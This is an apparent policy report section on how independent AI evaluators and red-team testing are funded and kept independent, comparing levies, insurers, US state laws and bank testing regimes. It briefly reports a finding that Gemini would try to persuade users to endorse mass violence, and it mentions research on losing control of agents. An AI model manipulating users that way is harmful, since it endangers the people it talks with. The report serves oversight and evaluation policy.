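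### How much capacity exists

Independent evaluators have far more money than they had a year ago. METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). CNBC also reports that Vals AI, which sells tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 this year and raised $40 million.

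METR has fewer than 50 staff and $71 million in funding commitments. If 50 people all earned its highest advertised salary, $503,000, they would cost about $35 million a year with benefits, and the commitments would last about two years, not counting computing costs. Most of the staff presumably earn less, so the money should last longer. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* instead turns the $71 million into $142 million a year. That figure is less useful because it assumes donors will give as much again every six months and treats commitments that may cover several years as one year's income.

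But METR's money can't buy many hospital tests. If 100 hospital groups each ran the budgeted programme, they would need between 550 and 1,000 full-time staff. METR and Vals AI together have about 80, and METR's staff study whether developers could lose control of advanced agents. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed AI testers, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR's chief executive says she is short of researchers rather than funds, so more donations alone won't close the gap. Most of the people who test hospital software will have to come from hospitals and their suppliers.

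Small grants can still be useful. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, gave $500,000 to a team at the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The team had shown that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Founders Pledge says that Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is a funder's account of a project it supports, but it connects a finding to a repair, which many larger exercises failed to do.

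Founders Pledge also gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force. At $110 an hour, that pays for about 1,800 hours, or a little over one person-year. Grants like this suit a single investigation but are a poor basis for quarterly tests, because the team may have moved on to another project by the time a model changes.

### Who pays, and what the money can influence

A programme needs money that lasts and testers who can deliver bad news. No source reliably provides both:

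| Source of money | How long it lasts | Who could influence the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fees | While the developer wants the tests | The developer, especially if it is a large client |
| Philanthropy | One grant at a time | Donors, including any who own shares in a developer |
| Government grants | Often several years, but subject to politics | Ministers and officials |
| Pooled industry levy | Indefinitely, if the law makes it compulsory | Whoever runs the fund |
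| Insurers' requirements | While companies want the insurance | Insurers, who care most about losses they would have to cover |
| Customers' contracts | As long as the contract | Whichever side chooses the testers |

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that fees are a problem even when an evaluator gets paid whatever it finds. After an unfavourable report, the evaluator has to wonder "Is my business going to dry up?" because it may not get the next contract.

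Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says in its announcement that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists yet and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Until then, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

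Accenture is less likely than a small evaluator to depend on the fees. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would add only about 0.3%. Its other business with Anthropic is the larger concern. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. NPR adds that Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to other companies, and that neither company's press release mentioned a possible conflict. An Accenture manager who sells Claude to clients has a reason to dislike a harsh report on it, even if the manager never contacts the evaluators.

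The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on the day of the announcement, setting three minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The letter doesn't rule out all fees, so a specialist firm could pass if Anthropic paid it a fixed amount and bought nothing else from it.

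### METR's independence

METR has gone further than the letter requires. It does its assessments without payment, and it can't accept donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?* Its supporters include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. Having a variety of donors makes it harder for any one of them to influence a report, though METR doesn't publish how much of its budget each provides.

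METR has said that its free use of developers' models and its access to unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Paying for its own tokens would solve only part of this problem, because only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. METR has more freedom with models that anyone can download. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek's models that it made without the company's involvement.

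Critics have focused on personal and indirect ties. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's links to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. The essay compares METR with an accounting firm, whose staff would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

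Some of the evidence comes from METR itself, which has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also houses some AI company employees, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff. METR replied to Sacks's criticism by saying that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but that doesn't address the friendships. It has since adopted a conflict of interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Robin Bloomfield, a veteran of nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. That is true in a field this small, but METR could still keep close friends and former colleagues of a company's staff off assessments of that company.

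Protos covered, but did not check, a viral claim that a foundation's Anthropic shares ultimately pay for METR's work. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the grant-makers named in the claim, said that the shares had not gone to his organisation. The claim needs supporting documents before anyone relies on it. The general worry is still reasonable, because a donor with a large stake in a developer could lose money from an unfavourable report, whether or not the donor ever interferes.

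Gyges's point about authority would hold even if METR had no ties at all, because Anthropic can end the arrangement.

Donor funding is also unstable. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still appealing for money for its main lines of work, nine months before it announced the $71 million. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds benchmarks, has seen similar swings. Its *Funders* lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. A hospital can't plan five years of testing around gifts that may more than double or disappear.

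### Money that neither side controls

Under a pooled levy, developers would fund evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Each developer would pay a share of its revenue into a fund, which would appoint the evaluators. A levy of 0.1% would take $500,000 a year from a company with annual revenue of $500 million, and $50 million from one with $50 billion. An evaluator that upset one developer could still get its next assignment from the fund. The fund's board would need protection from developers' influence, because developers who controlled it could collectively favour lenient evaluators.

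After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and financed it with a levy on those companies and on brokers. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the levy pays only for checks on the auditors, which is cheaper than paying for every audit.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent study of other ways to pay auditors. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could win auditing work,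 including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in its growth, but the rules they propose would constrain auditors, which counts in their favour.

Insurers could create regular demand by requiring an annual test before they renew a policy. They lose money if a test misses a costly fault, so they have reason to want good testers. They have much less reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim, such as worse drafts for Arabic-speaking patients who don't complain. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers in some countries are waiting for governments to decide whether policies may exclude AI risks. Until governments decide, insurance is a doubtful source of money for a programme that has to start next year.

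Funding tests through customers' contracts looks more promising for hospitals. Fifty hospital groups that use Epic's software could each pay $20,000 a year towards a shared $1 million test. They should choose the tester through their own committee and sign for several years. Epic could collect the money as part of the licence fee, as long as it can't withhold the money after a bad report. A small hospital couldn't negotiate this alone, but a purchasing group or a national health service could. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that governments require AI audits when they buy systems for health and defence.

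### What the laws would pay for

New US laws will bring auditors more work, but mostly from the developers of the largest models. Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the California and New York laws that the Illinois law draws on, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, do not require such audits.

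| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it requires | Does it require red-teaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from January 2028 | Annual independent audits of large developers' compliance | Not as part of the audit, unless the developer's own framework promises it |
| California SB 813 | Law; in force from January 2027 | Nothing of developers; creates a voluntary system of independent assessors | No |
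| California AB 1405 | Law | A state registry for AI auditors | No |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Nothing yet; it would create a role for independent verification organisations | Nothing in force |
| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement, September 2026 | Nothing enforceable; signatories pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | No |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the Illinois audit applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with exceptionally large amounts of computing power. Each must write and publish a safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says the framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and third-party evaluations, among other subjects. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and publishing the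 results. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 and audits start a year later, which gives new auditing firms some time to hire.

Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes the audits as a check on whether developers comply with their own frameworks. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that outside experts will test the model for biological misuse before release. An auditor can confirm that they did by reading the contract and interviewing them. If the framework doesn't specify how long the testing should last, two days may be enough to comply, while a developer that promises 20 days and provides 15 could fail. This gives developers a reason to promise little, unless the state or their customers object to a weak framework.

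The fines are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft, which sells software to governments, summarises them as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's sales. Developers may worry more about the published results, because a large customer can read them before signing a contract.

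Even this limited duty could strain the supply of auditors. METR has six people inside Anthropic. If ten developers each needed a team that size, the teams would total 60 people, more than METR's whole staff. Accounting firms could fill many of these jobs, since checking records against a framework requires fewer rare skills than attacking a model. That would help developers comply, but it might shift money from tests to paperwork.

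California has set up institutions for AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored it, calls it a voluntary framework. Independent verification organisations will assess AI systems, and the state will set requirements for the organisations' expertise and methods. AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors. The two bills should help buyers recognise competent assessors, and other states could later refer to them in stricter laws. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills, which cost a developer little unless it chooses to take part.

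The FRONTIER Act would bring IVOs into federal law. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, and Freedman's group, Fathom, helped draft it. Under the model Fathom proposed in 2025, the government licenses private organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, such testers could become dependent on developers' money and "start rubber-stamping stuff". The risk of losing their licence gives testers a reason not to do this, but they remain dependent on developers if developers still choose and pay them.

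The White House Accord is one page long and has no such mechanism. A company could satisfy its wording with an auditor who reads policies but never prompts the model.

None of these measures would pay for the hospital group's testers. A missed case of chest pain in a message draft is not a catastrophic risk under these laws, and the hospital group isn't a frontier developer. The group may learn more about the model underneath its assistant, but it has to find the money to test the assistant.

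Voluntary schemes can last if customers pay attention to them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives the example of Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings are valuable to them. The comparison works better for the AI model than for the hospital's assistant, because each hospital can set its own instructions and permissions for the same assistant, whereas every buyer of the same car gets the same brakes.

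### What banks already pay for

The Bank of England launched CBEST, a regular system of realistic attack tests for banks, in 2014. Specialists first study who might attack a particular bank and how, and a red team then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems. TIBER-EU, a similar framework from the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks, followed in 2018. Neither was a general legal duty at first, although a British bank would find it hard to refuse its supervisor's request.

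The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, made such testing compulsory for some institutions. Since January 2025, authorities have selected which banks and other financial companies must do it, based on their importance and risk. Each must run a full test at least every three years, though the authority can change the interval. The test must cover several or all of the company's critical functions on live systems, and the EU's detailed rules require at least 12 weeks of active attacks. Most financial companies outside this group must run simpler tests of their important systems every year.

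The companies pay for the testing. As a rough estimate, four testers working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks at $170 an hour would cost about $326,000, or $109,000 a year spread over three years. A consulting firm would charge more, and the estimate excludes research on likely attackers, the bank's own staff and repairs. A large bank can easily afford this but a small hospital can't, which is a reason to require the full test only of important institutions, as DORA does.

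A bank pays for the test but doesn't fully control it. The authority approves the scope and follows the test, and the bank must then send it a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them. A bank that uses its own staff as testers must bring in outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders. Outside testers still have a paying client to please, but they know that a supervisor will read the result. Illinois doesn't similarly require anyone to attack a model and show the state a plan for fixing the faults.

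A three-year interval would be far too long for the message assistant, which may run on several different models in that time. The hospital group plans 12 rounds in three years. Health authorities could combine the two schedules by having the hospital run quarterly rounds and outside testers examine the most widely used products in more depth every year or two.

DORA also allows several banks to pool their testing of a shared supplier if a test for one bank could disrupt the supplier's other customers. One bank leads the test, and the supplier can hire the outside testers directly. Hospitals could do the same with Epic. One large hospital group would lead the test on a copy of the assistant, the others would share the cost and supply clinicians, and a health regulator would receive the repair plan. Such a test needs a contract or a legal duty behind it so that testing continues even if the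 people who arranged the first one lose interest.
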